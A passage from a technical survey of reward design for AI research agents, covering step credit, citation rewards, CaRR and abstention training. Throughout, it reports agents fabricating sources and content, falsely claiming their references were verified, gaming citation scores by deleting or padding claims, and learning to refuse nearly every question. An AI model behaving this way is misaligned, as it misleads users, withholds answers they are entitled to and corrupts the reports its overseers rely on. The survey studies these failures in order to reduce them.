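| *AgentCPM-Report*, first phase | Number of sections, quality, truthfulness | Overlap with reference documents | Length, quality, support for claims, citations, when to stop | – |
| *AgentCPM-Report*, second phase | – | – | – | Overall quality, including comprehensiveness and insight |

On DeepResearch Bench, the agent scored 46.7 after SFT, 48.8 after training on skills and 50.1 after training on whole reports. On DeepConsult, a set of business questions, training on skills barely changed the score (6.04 to 6.06), while training on whole reports raised it to 6.60. So better outlines and paragraphs didn't reliably make better reports. Whole-report training came after skills training, so some of the later gain may also reflect longer training.

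### Objections to grading each step

Each additional grade is another that the judge can get wrong and the policy can exploit. Grading searches by what they find can also penalize well-chosen searches that happen to find little.

Dr.Credit is clearly open to the second objection. Its instructions to the judge give 0 to pages that fail to load or contain no relevant facts, and these zeros count in the average. In the bus-lane example, the sensible search for accident figures has the same process advantage as the pointless repeat. The absence of published figures may be worth telling the reader, but the agent gets no process credit for discovering it. Dr.Credit also undervalues confirmation, because a second source that gives the same figure earns nothing unless it is materially stronger than the first.

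The pressure also affects some successful searches. A page that adds one partial clue earns 0.2, so its process advantage is negative if the average credit is 0.5. New evidence usually becomes scarcer as research goes on, so this mainly affects later searches. During training, turns per rollout dropped from 13.2 to 7.8. *Dr.Credit* presents this as efficiency, and the higher benchmark scores support this. But an agent that had learned to avoid uncertain searches would also take fewer turns, and benchmarks that mostly measure coverage might not reveal the loss.

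There is better evidence that Dr.Credit limits one obvious exploit, repeatedly collecting pages that say the same thing. Page visits were graded with and without the list of established points. Of the judgements that gave a page the highest level of credit without the list, 20.9% fell to zero with it for the GRPO agent, compared with 12.0% for the Dr.Credit agent. The agent trained with process credit was apparently less likely to fetch evidence it already had. In theory, another loophole remains, because credit is limited to 1 per step and an agent could therefore earn more by opening two rich pages in separate steps than by opening them together.

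RubricEM is better able to reward a reasonable search that found nothing, because its judge evaluates how the agent does its research. The criteria can cover whether a query was specific, whether the agent changed course when the evidence required it, and whether it checked a claim against several sources. But the policy writes an assessment of its progress after every search, and it could learn to describe careful research without doing any. The judge may also take ideas from the policy's own rubrics when writing criteria, which gives the policy some indirect influence over its grades.

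Li and colleagues anticipated some of this and told the judge not to write criteria that merely check for the required tags or reward obedience to a bad plan. They also tested whether the judge was inferring the quality of the earlier stages from the final answer. When they hid the answer, 89.9% of 2,045 judgements stayed exactly the same. This is some evidence against that bias, but the judge could still be consistently wrong, because the test didn't compare its grades with those of human experts.

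Rewarding only the final answer leaves out information about the earlier stages. Grading each stage adds that information, but it also adds the judge's errors. Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of their method, that stage rewards come closer to the ideal signal than final-answer rewards when the missing information outweighs the accumulated errors. Whether this condition holds in practice depends on the judge.

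Keeping the report's grade in the reward for each step offers some protection. When *Dr.Credit* removed that grade from the reward for searches and page visits, leaving only process credit, the average score on three benchmarks fell by 2.3 points. The report's grade evidently measured something about useful research that the process scores did not.

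## Checking citations and sources

A checker can compare each citation with a text outside the report, which seems to make citations easier to grade than the rest of the report. But people use "accurate citation" to mean at least five different things. The table lists these meanings, with a way the bus-lane report could fail on each.

| Property | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The source exists | The report links to a page on the city's website that never existed |
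| The source supports the claim | The report cites the city's evaluation for a fall from 30 minutes to 16, but the evaluation gives 26 |
| Every claim that needs support has it | The report says without a citation that cycling accidents doubled |
| The source is reliable | The report takes its figures from an anonymous blog |
| The finding originated in the source | The report cites a newspaper article that repeats the city's figure |

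Origin matters partly because five newspaper articles that repeat the city's figure look like five sources but contain only one measurement. A citation that seems to have all five properties can still support a false claim. For example, a report could cite the city's evaluation for the claim of a four-minute saving, which is false.

Two measures cover the first three properties, but neither covers reliability or origin. *Citation precision* is the share of cited claims that their cited sources support. *Citation recall* is the share of claims needing support that have a supporting citation. An invented source lowers precision and adds nothing to recall, since it can't support anything.

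### From claims to verdicts

Checkers usually work in four steps, each of which can go wrong. They extract the claims from a report, pair each claim with its citations, fetch the cited text and have a judge decide whether the text supports the claim.

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as one claim. Suppose a report cites the city's evaluation for the sentence "The lanes cut bus journeys to 26 minutes and doubled cycling accidents", but the evaluation supports only half of it. A checker could count the sentence as one partly supported claim, or as one supported claim and one unsupported claim. The checker also has to decide which uncited claims need a source, and a lenient checker raises recall because it counts fewer claims.

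Pairing claims with citations is hard when a report puts a single citation at the end of a paragraph, because the citation might cover one sentence or all of them. DR Tulu avoids this by wrapping the exact words of a claim in a tag that identifies the retrieved passage. Shao and colleagues note that commercial agents typically give only a web address, so the checker has to find the relevant passage on the page.

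Fetching a source's text often fails for reasons unrelated to the report. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, requested about 168,000 addresses that three models had cited. Websites refused 6.6% to 17.0% of the requests, depending on the model, and most of these sites belonged to academic publishers. Nearly all of these pages opened in an automated browser, so the sites were mostly blocking simple programs.

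A paywall may leave the checker with only a title or an abstract. One judge prompt from Shao and colleagues accepts a title alone as support if it suggests that the paper is relevant to the claim. It also leaves a claim out of the count if the cited page is empty or returns an error. Both rules can make a report look better supported than it is.

Web pages change, so a checker that fetches a page months later may not see the text the agent read. Developers can avoid this problem in training by saving the text that the agent's tools returned. Outside evaluators of commercial agents usually can't, because they see only the final report.

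Even with the right text, partial support is difficult to judge. Under the prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC*, a statement is fully supported if the passage supports "most information" in it, and partially supported if the passage supports more than half of it, even if the passage contradicts a small part. Consider the claim that rush-hour bus journeys on the new lanes fell from 30 minutes to 16 after 2015. One number differs from the city's evaluation, and that number is the finding. Everything else matches, so a judge could follow these instructions and give the claim partial or even full support.

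### How often deployed agents get citations wrong

Rao and colleagues also tested web addresses from reports that ten systems had written for DeepResearch Bench. If an address failed to open, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. If they found one, they counted the page as real but now offline. Otherwise, they counted the address as invented.

| System | Addresses tested | Addresses per question | Dead | Invented |
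|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Google's research agent, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11,309 | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Eight models with ordinary web search | 7,839 | 3.0 to 24.3 | 6.8% | 4.8% |

The "dead" column includes the invented addresses. Together, the two research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, more than twice the rate of the search models. But Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of those addresses, and OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than the search models did, so the result is weak evidence that longer research leads to more invention. Google has since released newer agents.

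About 65% of the dead addresses from OpenAI's agent had once led to real pages. DeepResearch Bench had collected the reports before Rao and colleagues checked the addresses, so some of these pages may have disappeared after the agent read them. Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented addresses as lower bounds, but they also count a real page as invented if it has gone offline and the archive never copied it, which raises the rate.

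Dead links are fairly easy to repair. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their own answers to 435 expert questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed. GPT-5.1 gave 11.1 links per question in this test, compared with 46.4 in the main study. The two set-ups differed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from dropping citations and how much from replacing them.

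A cited source can exist without supporting the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 citations by biomedical research agents, first for whether the cited record existed and then for whether it supported the claim. The agents had invented only about 35 of the identifiers, or 0.7%, but 15.9% of the real records didn't support the claims. Checking only for existence would have missed almost all of the bad citations. GLM-5.1 was an exception, as only 84.7% of its citations existed, and most of the identifiers it invented were clinical trial registration numbers.

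*ReportBench* (2025), which tests agents on writing academic surveys, found two kinds of citation error. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a system that estimates the number of bus passengers from video and cited a web address that doesn't exist. OpenAI's research agent cited a real source for a claim that didn't match it.

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited deployed search engines and research agents statement by statement. One matrix records which sources each statement cites, and another records which sources support it. Comparing them reveals citations to the wrong source and statements that none of the listed sources supports. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. Research agents could cite very thoroughly and still make many unsupported statements.

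Missing support is a large problem on ScholarQA-CS2 too. Shao and colleagues report a precision of 77.4 and a recall of 43.1 for OpenAI's research agent, and 47.3 and 37.6 for Perplexity's. OpenAI's agent supplied only web addresses, so the researchers had to scrape the pages, and failed scrapes may have lowered its scores.

### What deletion does to the scores

Suppose a report on the bus lanes makes 20 claims, all of which need support. It cites sources for 12 of them, and the sources support 9. Its precision is 9/12, or 0.75, and its recall is 9/20, or 0.45. The table shows how different revisions would change these scores.

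| Revision | Claims | Cited | Supported | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Remove the three bad citations but keep the claims | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Delete the three unsupported cited claims | 17 | 9 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Correct those three claims to match their sources | 20 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Find support for the eight uncited claims | 20 | 20 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
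| Delete all eleven unsupported claims | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Deleting the three unsupported cited claims improves both scores without any new evidence. Deleting the eight uncited claims as well makes both scores perfect but leaves the report with fewer than half its original claims.

Sometimes the agent should learn to delete a claim, for example if it made up the one about cycling accidents. If the city's evaluation gives 26 minutes and the report says 16, the agent should correct the number. If the claim is true but the agent cited the wrong page, it should look for the right one. And if a thorough search finds nothing on a point that matters to the user, the report should say so instead of dropping the subject.

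Precision and recall count only the claims that remain, so they can't show whether the agent corrected a claim or deleted it. Correction scores slightly better, with a recall of 0.60 instead of 0.53, but it requires the agent to read its sources more carefully. A policy can discover deletion simply by writing less.

A rubric can discourage an agent from dropping important claims. For example, if one criterion requires a report to state the effect on car journeys, a report that omits it loses credit. But if the generated rubric doesn't cover a finding, an agent that drops it may raise its citation score without lowering its rubric score.

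### DR Tulu's citation reward

Shao and colleagues combine two measures in DR Tulu's citation reward:

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of valid citations

A citation is valid if its identifier belongs to a passage that the agent's tools returned. Software can check this without a judge, so the agent gains nothing by inventing an identifier. However, this part of the reward depends on the share of citations that are valid, so a report with only one citation earns the full 0.4 if that citation is valid.

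The claim score combines recall and precision for each claim:

claim score = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

The judge gives a cited claim a recall of 1 if the cited passages fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't support it. Precision is 1 if the passages are relevant and 0 if they aren't. An uncited claim gets a precision of 1, and its recall is 1 if it needs no citation and 0 if it does. If precision and recall are both 0, the score is 0.

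A partly supported claim with relevant passages has a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1, so it earns about two-thirds of full credit (2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67). Precision has little influence on the score because an unsupported claim already scores 0 through its recall, and a passage that supports a claim is almost always relevant to it. The judge also reads all the passages cited for a claim together, so one good passage can make up for several useless ones.

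If all the citations in the example above are valid, the original report gets a citation reward of 0.67. Deleting the three unsupported cited claims raises it to 0.72, correcting them raises it to 0.76, and deleting all eleven unsupported claims raises it to 1.00. Padding the original report with ten statements that need no citation, such as descriptions of its own structure, raises the average claim score from 0.45 to 0.63 and the reward to 0.78. The rubric reward would have to counter these incentives to delete claims and add padding.

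The reward also encourages copying, since the safest way to write a supported claim is to repeat the source. DR Tulu's criteria against copying are meant to suppress this. *DEEPRUBRIC* uses the same 0.6 and 0.4 weights, and its judge prompt encourages copying more explicitly by describing a fully supported statement and its passage as "almost identical".

Copied sentences may be true, but users want a research report to compare and combine its sources. The city's evaluation might give the times for buses and cars but not which group gained more. A strict judge could then mark the report's comparison as unsupported, even though it follows from the two figures.

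In a sample report by DR Tulu on how a particular gene variant causes disease, the main conclusion is the agent's own inference and is outside the citation tags. The tags that follow it enclose safer statements, such as that the ClinVar database classifies the variant as pathogenic. Someone checking only the tagged text could therefore find full support for it without testing the conclusion.

Shao and colleagues tested the citation reward by splitting one training run at step 650. One branch kept the reward and the other dropped it, and both continued to step 1,300.

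| Citation reward after step 650 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 42.7 | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.1 | 60.6 |
| Off | 44.7 | 71.9 | 86.7 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

The two branches performed comparably even on ScholarQA-CS2, where citations account for half the score. Shao and colleagues conclude that the rubric reward drives most of DR Tulu's gains. That is reasonable for these 650 steps, but both branches had already trained with the citation reward for the first 650 steps, so the comparison can't show whether the policy would have learned to cite well without that reward.

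The main run suggests the reward's effect can fade. Shao and colleagues switched it off after step 650 because it had stopped improving and its many judge calls slowed training. They switched it back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. Between SFT and the end of training, precision on ScholarQA-CS2 rose from 65.3 to 90.5 and recall from 51.6 to 71.6. The researchers lacked the compute for a full comparison of the auxiliary rewards, so the citation reward's share of that improvement is unknown.

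### Citation-aware rubric rewards

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses citations to check whether an agent has worked through every part of a question. Its method, citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR), trains agents on difficult search questions with short stored answers.

One of these questions starts with a charity that raises money for three health organisations. One of them later occupied a former college in a city that was once a country's capital. The clues then lead from the city's bus station to a highway, and the task is to name the body that took over a scenic road beside a river in the early 1970s. The answer is the St. Lawrence Parks Commission.

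An agent trained only on correct answers used the last few clues to find the road. In its reasoning, it guessed that the city might be Ottawa or St. Paul, but it was Kingston, Ontario. It then left the city out of its explanation and cited Wikipedia for the few claims it made. If those pages support the claims, citation precision and recall are both perfect, even though the agent skipped most of the question.

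CaRR makes such gaps count. Before training, a model splits each question into statements of one fact each, with placeholders for the *hidden entities* that the agent has to find, such as the charity and the city. These statements serve as the rubric. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, then helps to grade each rollout in three steps:

1. **Names.** The judge reads the final response and records the name it gives for each hidden entity. A statement goes forward only if the response names every entity in it.
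2. **Support.** Software extracts the cited addresses and collects the text that the agent saw at each one. The judge decides whether this text fully supports each statement once the names replace the placeholders.
3. **Connection.** Software links supported statements that share an entity. Starting from the final answer, it follows these links and keeps only the statements it can reach. A true statement about an unrelated city therefore earns nothing.

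The rubric reward is the fraction of statements that pass all three steps. The question determines the total number of statements, so deleting a claim can't raise the reward, as it can with DR Tulu's formula.

In the second step, the judge reads the text from all the cited pages together, so a claim with the wrong citation can pass if another cited page supports it. This also creates an incentive to cite every page the agent found, so Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 addresses per response. In a test on questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the trained agent cited only 4.3 pages on average.

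The names also don't have to match the ones used to construct the question. This allows other routes to an answer, but a wrong entity can earn credit if the sources happen to fit the statements about it.

### Combining evidence with a correct answer

CaRR adds the rubric reward only if the final answer is correct:

reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (rubric reward / highest rubric reward in the group)

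Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose rollout A answers correctly and meets 8 of 10 statements, B answers correctly and meets 4, and C answers wrongly but meets 8. Their rewards are 1.00, 0.85 and 0. When every rollout in a group is correct, CaRR still gives higher rewards to the better-supported ones, but the weight of 0.3 makes no difference because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

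Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn when training a 4-billion-parameter model. All four benchmarks in the table use short answers.

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Reward for the answer alone | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 28.7 |
| CaRR | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 | 36.6 |
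| CaRR without the names step | 16.5 | 23.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 | 34.3 |
| CaRR without the connection step | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 | 31.9 |
| CaRR with rubric rewards for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 | 27.1 |

The connection step mattered more than the names step. Without it, agents learned to find entities that fitted single statements but were unrelated to the answer. Raising the rubric weight from 0.1 to 0.5 also raised the average from 30.8 to 32.4. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a version without the support step, so the experiment can't show how much the citations contributed.

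The last row matters most for research reports. When wrong answers could also earn the rubric reward, the agent did worse than after SFT alone. Zhang and colleagues explain that wrong rollouts could then receive positive advantages in groups with few correct ones. CaRR prevents this by comparing the final answer with a stored one, but open research questions have no stored answer.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics depend on how the questions were built and may not suit open questions where the user leaves requirements unstated. Even so, the agents they trained improved at writing reports.

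Even on short-answer questions, the agents left many clues unsupported. On a set of BrowseComp questions that all the compared agents solved, the larger CaRR agent satisfied an average of 5.2 of 10.1 statements, compared with 4.5 for the SFT agent and 4.0 for the agent trained on answers alone.

People checked the judge's decisions on 10 rollouts. It was right on 97.7% of 128 hidden entities and 95.1% of 164 statements, or about 3 and 8 errors. If the 164 statement decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 91% to 98%. But the uncertainty is greater because they come from only 10 rollouts, and a judge that misreads one page may make several related errors. The rollouts also came from the SFT model, which hadn't yet trained against this judge. A policy that learns to write for the judge could produce mistakes that this check would not reveal.

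### Reliable and original sources

CaRR checks what a source contains, but not whether the source is trustworthy. In one published BrowseComp example, the CaRR agent correctly answered a question about a spy who blew his cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers, but it cited a fan-run wiki for much of his career and a personal blog for the incident. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the blog described a former acquaintance recognising the spy. It noticed that this didn't match the question and cited the blog anyway.

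Some newer training methods reward other aspects of how an agent uses sources. *SOAR* (2026), for example, has a search agent state which source its evidence came from, and rewards the agent when the stated source matches the evidence and when its short answer is correct. This encourages honest labels, but an honestly labelled source, such as a blog, may still be unreliable.

*STAMP* (2026) uses citations to assign credit during training. A verifier with access to a reference determines which cited documents support the needed evidence, and the search or page visit that first found each one receives credit. This teaches the agent which of its steps produced usable sources. However, finding a newspaper article also earns credit if it supports the evidence as well as the original study does.

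*ATTRICITE* (2026) comes closer to rewarding the choice of source. It trains Qwen3-4B to identify the paper that an author cited in a passage. The agent has five actions for searching and reading before it must choose, and the search results exclude the paper containing the passage, so the agent can't look up the answer in that paper's bibliography. The reward is all or nothing and depends only on the final choice. This makes one part of citation quality automatically checkable, but it treats the author's choice as the only correct one. If the author cited a review, an agent that chooses the original experiment gets no reward.

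None of these rewards directly measures a source's reliability, which depends partly on the claim it is cited for. The city's website is a good source for the date the bus lanes opened, but a weaker one for whether they were a success. A rubric could address this by requiring a particular kind of evidence. When Shao and colleagues evaluated reports on gene variants, they checked whether the cited statements contained the type of evidence the question asked for, such as laboratory tests on patients' cells. They used this check only for evaluation, and the questions had to specify in advance what good evidence would look like.

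## What the reward teaches about admitting failure

A citation check can only grade the claims a report makes, but sometimes an agent searches and finds nothing. If a user asks how the bus lanes affected cycling accidents, the agent will find no published figures. Whether training encourages it to admit this depends on how the judge grades the alternatives.

### Four ways to express doubt

An agent with no evidence on a point can respond in several ways that all sound modest. The table shows how a judge would probably grade each response on the presence criterion "The report states how the lanes affected cycling accidents".

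| Behaviour | Example | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer | "I cannot answer the question about accidents." | Not met |
| Reporting a failed search | "Neither the city nor the police publish accident figures for these streets." | Not met |
| Stating a claim with calibrated doubt | "Accidents probably rose (60% confidence), because cyclists now share a lane with buses." | Met |
| Decorative hedging | "Accidents may well have doubled, although more research is needed." | Met |

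A flat statement that accidents doubled would probably earn credit too. The criterion therefore scores a useful account of a failed search the same as saying nothing, and lower than a made-up claim. Presence criteria usually carry most of a rubric's weight, so this affects much of the reward.

An absence criterion, such as "The report makes no unsupported claim about accidents", would penalize the invented figures, but a report that never mentions accidents also meets it. Neither type of criterion rewards telling the reader that the figures are missing.

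An agent's doubt is calibrated if, for example, about 60% of the claims it makes with 60% confidence are true. A single sentence can't show this, because "60%" can be as uninformative as "may well". Distinguishing calibrated doubt from hedging added for show requires many claims whose truth is known.

Researchers often treat different ways of not answering as the same behaviour. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), the judge is told to count admitted ignorance, high uncertainty and objections to the question as abstention. *PassiveQA* (2026) makes a finer distinction, between a topic that is absent from a collection and one that is covered but without the required information. That difference matters to someone deciding whether to look elsewhere.

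An agent that reports a failed search can also lose citation credit, because it is hard to cite a page as evidence that a figure is missing. DR Tulu's citation reward, for example, gives no credit for an uncited sentence if the judge decides that the sentence needs a source.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a true claim earns 1 and "not found" earns 0. If the claim is false, the judge wrongly gives it full credit with probability *f*, and otherwise catches it and deducts a penalty *L*. If the claim has a probability *p* of being true, its expected reward is

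p + (1 − p) × (f − (1 − f) × L)

Stating the claim pays when this is above 0. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > (L − f / (1 − f)) / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 and a perfect judge, a claim has a positive expected reward if it is more than 50% likely to be true. If the judge misses one false claim in five, the threshold falls to 37.5%. The table gives other cases.

| Penalty (L) | Judge misses no false claims | Judge misses 20% | Judge misses 50% |
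|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always pays | Always pays | Always pays |
| 0.25 | Above 20% | Always pays | Always pays |
| 1 | Above 50% | Above 37.5% | Always pays |
| 3 | Above 75% | Above 69% | Above 50% |

The first row describes an ordinary presence criterion, which a false figure and a missing one both fail. DEEPRUBRIC's grading scale works this way. So does the judge prompt for reports in *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026), which requires a "no" whether the answer is absent or contradicted.

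A small penalty for false claims may not discourage guessing. If the judge misses 20% of false claims, guessing has a higher expected reward than admitting failure, however unlikely the guess is to be right, until the penalty exceeds 0.25. Raising the threshold for guessing to a 50% chance of being right requires a penalty of 1.5. Judges also reject some true claims, which raises the threshold further. With a penalty of 1, the threshold would rise from 37.5% to 43% if the judge also rejected and penalised one true claim in ten.

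The policy doesn't have to calculate any of this. GRPO makes claims more likely wherever they have earned more than admissions.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never a model's best response on any test that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, whatever the model believes about the answer. They point out that search doesn't remove the problem, because this grading still rewards a guess when a search fails. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), also argues that grading for accuracy rewards unwarranted guessing.

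Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, is the closest to report grading, because a language model grades each response from 1 to 10 with a rubric. They found that "I don't know" might still score lower on this rubric than a fair answer containing false statements.

They propose stating a confidence target *t* in every question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This penalty produces the thresholds in the table's perfect-judge column. (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% target, but the formula gives 3.) Stating the target tells the model how cautious to be, so one model can suit both risky and harmless uses.

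The proposal is harder to apply to long text. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a response as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they say that degrees of error would be more natural. If a report has 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 36%. With a 50% target, the agent could keep at most 13 of them. Penalizing the whole report for any falsehood would therefore discourage long reports even when every claim is well supported.

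### How often research agents fabricate

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by the OPPO AI Agent Team, provides the most detailed count of failures in research reports. It introduces FINDER, a benchmark of 100 tasks that experts adapted from DeepResearch Bench by adding detailed instructions and 419 checklist items. To classify failures, the team had five language models from different companies describe what had gone wrong in about 1,000 reports, then worked with human experts to reduce these descriptions to 14 failure modes.

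| Stage | Failure mode | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Misunderstood requirements | 10.55 |
| Reasoning | Shallow analysis | 11.09 |
| Reasoning | Narrow analysis | 0.90 |
| Reasoning | Rigid planning | 5.60 |
| Retrieval | Too little outside information | 16.30 |
| Retrieval | Poor use of information found | 2.26 |
| Retrieval | Poor integration of sources | 2.91 |
| Retrieval | Poor presentation of evidence | 2.91 |
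| Retrieval | Missing verification | 8.72 |
| Generation | Repetition | 2.51 |
| Generation | Poor structure | 2.26 |
| Generation | Wrong style or format | 10.73 |
| Generation | Lack of rigour | 4.31 |
| Generation | Fabrication | 18.95 |

Fabrication is the most common failure. It accounts for 18.95% of all labelled failures, not 18.95% of reports.

This share also depends on where the boundaries between categories fall, and a count of every invention would probably be higher. Perplexity's research agent had to review two decades of work on corrosion inhibitors but couldn't access the necessary databases. It filled all 11 planned chapters anyway with material it invented, which the team used as an example of rigid planning. Another report contained a claim that all its references had been cross-verified, although several led to missing pages. The team used that as an example of missing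 verification.

Some labels also rest on plausibility. In a report on investors, Kimi K2 credited one investor with an audited annual return of 30.2% from 2003 to 2023. The team considers the figure likely to be fabricated because such records are generally not public. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the model made up the figure.

The published scores allow a rough comparison between systems. They convert the number of generation failures, E, into 100 × cos(E/100 × 90°). Inverting this formula gives 29 failures on the 100 tasks for Google's agent and 87 for Kimi K2. Yet Kimi K2 ranked second of 13 entries for overall report quality. Its failures could include repetition or poor formatting as well as fabrication, but a judge can evidently rate reports highly despite many of them.

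Reports with too little outside information also tended to contain fabrications, as expected when agents have an incentive to guess. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Google's agent found the right countries but not the figures it needed to rank them. It estimated the figures and got the order wrong. According to *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), research agents may also answer a broader or different question with good citations when a user leaves something out, usually without saying that anything was missing.

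These failures can't be blamed on judged rewards alone. Developers of several of these systems haven't disclosed how they trained them, and language models invent facts even without this kind of training.

### Rewards for abstaining

More direct evidence comes from search agents that give short answers, because a stored answer shows which guesses were wrong. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained by GRPO to answer correctly. The prompt told both models to say "I don't know" if they couldn't solve a question. The reported percentages correspond to these counts on 80 questions:

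| Model | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33 | 15 | 32 |
| After reinforcement learning | 41 | 3 | 36 |

Training produced eight more correct answers but four more wrong ones, and almost eliminated "I don't know" responses. The sample is small, but a reward with no penalty for wrong answers should produce this pattern.

Rewarding abstention can do worse damage. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. Without prior SFT, an abstention reward of just 0.05 led the model to abstain on 99.9% of questions and answer none correctly. With no abstention reward, the same model answered 49.3% correctly.

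Expected reward alone doesn't explain this, because answering scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the chance of being right exceeds 5%. The cause is probably how GRPO scales rewards. Suppose seven of eight rollouts give wrong answers and one abstains. The abstention's reward is only 0.05, but its advantage is 2.65, the same as a single correct answer with a reward of 1 would get in its place. Early in training, when many groups contain no correct answer, the policy can learn to abstain before it learns to search. Zhang, Fan and colleagues also note that refusing is easier than completing a search.

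Their solution is to vary the abstention reward by question. They first measure how often an agent that doesn't abstain answers the question correctly. If that share is p, the basic reward for abstaining is

abstention reward = 1 − p^γ

γ is called the "courage" factor. For a question the agent gets right 30% of the time, the reward for abstaining is 0.70 when γ is 1 but only 0.21 when γ is 0.2. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of success is above 50% in the first case and above about 25% in the second. The method also lowers the reward when the agent abstains more often than expected and raises it when the agent does so less often.

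The table gives results for models that had SFT first, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 1.2 | 43.6 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 23.9 | 27.3 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6 | 44.1 | 13.3 |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 19.2 | 27.9 |
| Adjusted, γ = 1 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 15.9 |

The adjusted reward with γ = 0.2 produced about as many wrong answers as the fixed reward of 0.2, but 4.1 points more correct ones. This is good evidence for taking each question's difficulty into account.

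The best setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Zhang, Fan and colleagues prefer γ = 0.2, based on their own combined measure. But if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, γ = 1 scores higher. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives 29.9 for γ = 1 and 25.0 for γ = 0.2. This dependence on harm supports the argument for stating the required confidence in the question.

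Liu and colleagues instead give abstaining a reward of 0.5 only if none of the eight rollouts on a question answers correctly. They mostly switch off this reward until accuracy stops improving, and after that they withhold it from questions on which the rollouts still give many different answers. *REIN* (2026), a method for reasoning models, also uses the group of rollouts to decide whether the model can answer a question, and penalises unnecessary abstention.

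With these controls, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 50.5%, only slightly below the 51.7% it reached with ordinary GRPO. Of the questions it answered, it got 57.8% right, up from 51.7%.

### The cost of needless refusal

An agent that abstains too often is also unreliable, because users lose answers it could have found. When Liu and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter model a reward of 0.5 for every abstention, it abstained on 53.1% of questions and its accuracy was 30.6%, compared with 45.1% under ordinary GRPO. Their full method reduced abstentions to 16.8% and raised accuracy to 44.8%. The group condition wasn't enough on its own. When they kept it but removed both timing controls, the model abstained on 35.2% of questions and its accuracy was 37.8%.

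Supervised fine-tuning can cause the same problem. Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on correct examples and, where it had found no correct answer, on admissions of ignorance. Average accuracy on the four benchmarks fell from 41.2% to 21.7%.

They also checked whether refusals were justified. For about 77% of the questions that the full method's 7-billion-parameter model refused, the GRPO model failed all five attempts. Some of the other 23% of refusals may also have been justified, because if the GRPO model gets a question right only once in five attempts, refusing may still be better than giving an answer that is probably wrong.

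Refusals may also affect some users more than others. Zhang, Fan and colleagues warn that basing the reward on past success could encourage refusals on minority cultures and less common languages, where models tend to perform worse. An agent trained this way might search properly for bus lanes in London but give up early on those in a small city with little coverage in English.

Asking for help can also leave the user with nothing. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and work-related research, found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro sometimes asked follow-up questions instead of starting the research. The test software couldn't reply, so these runs could end without a report, though in ordinary use a question might have been the right response. At least one policy trained with an AI judge has learned to earn reward by refusing.

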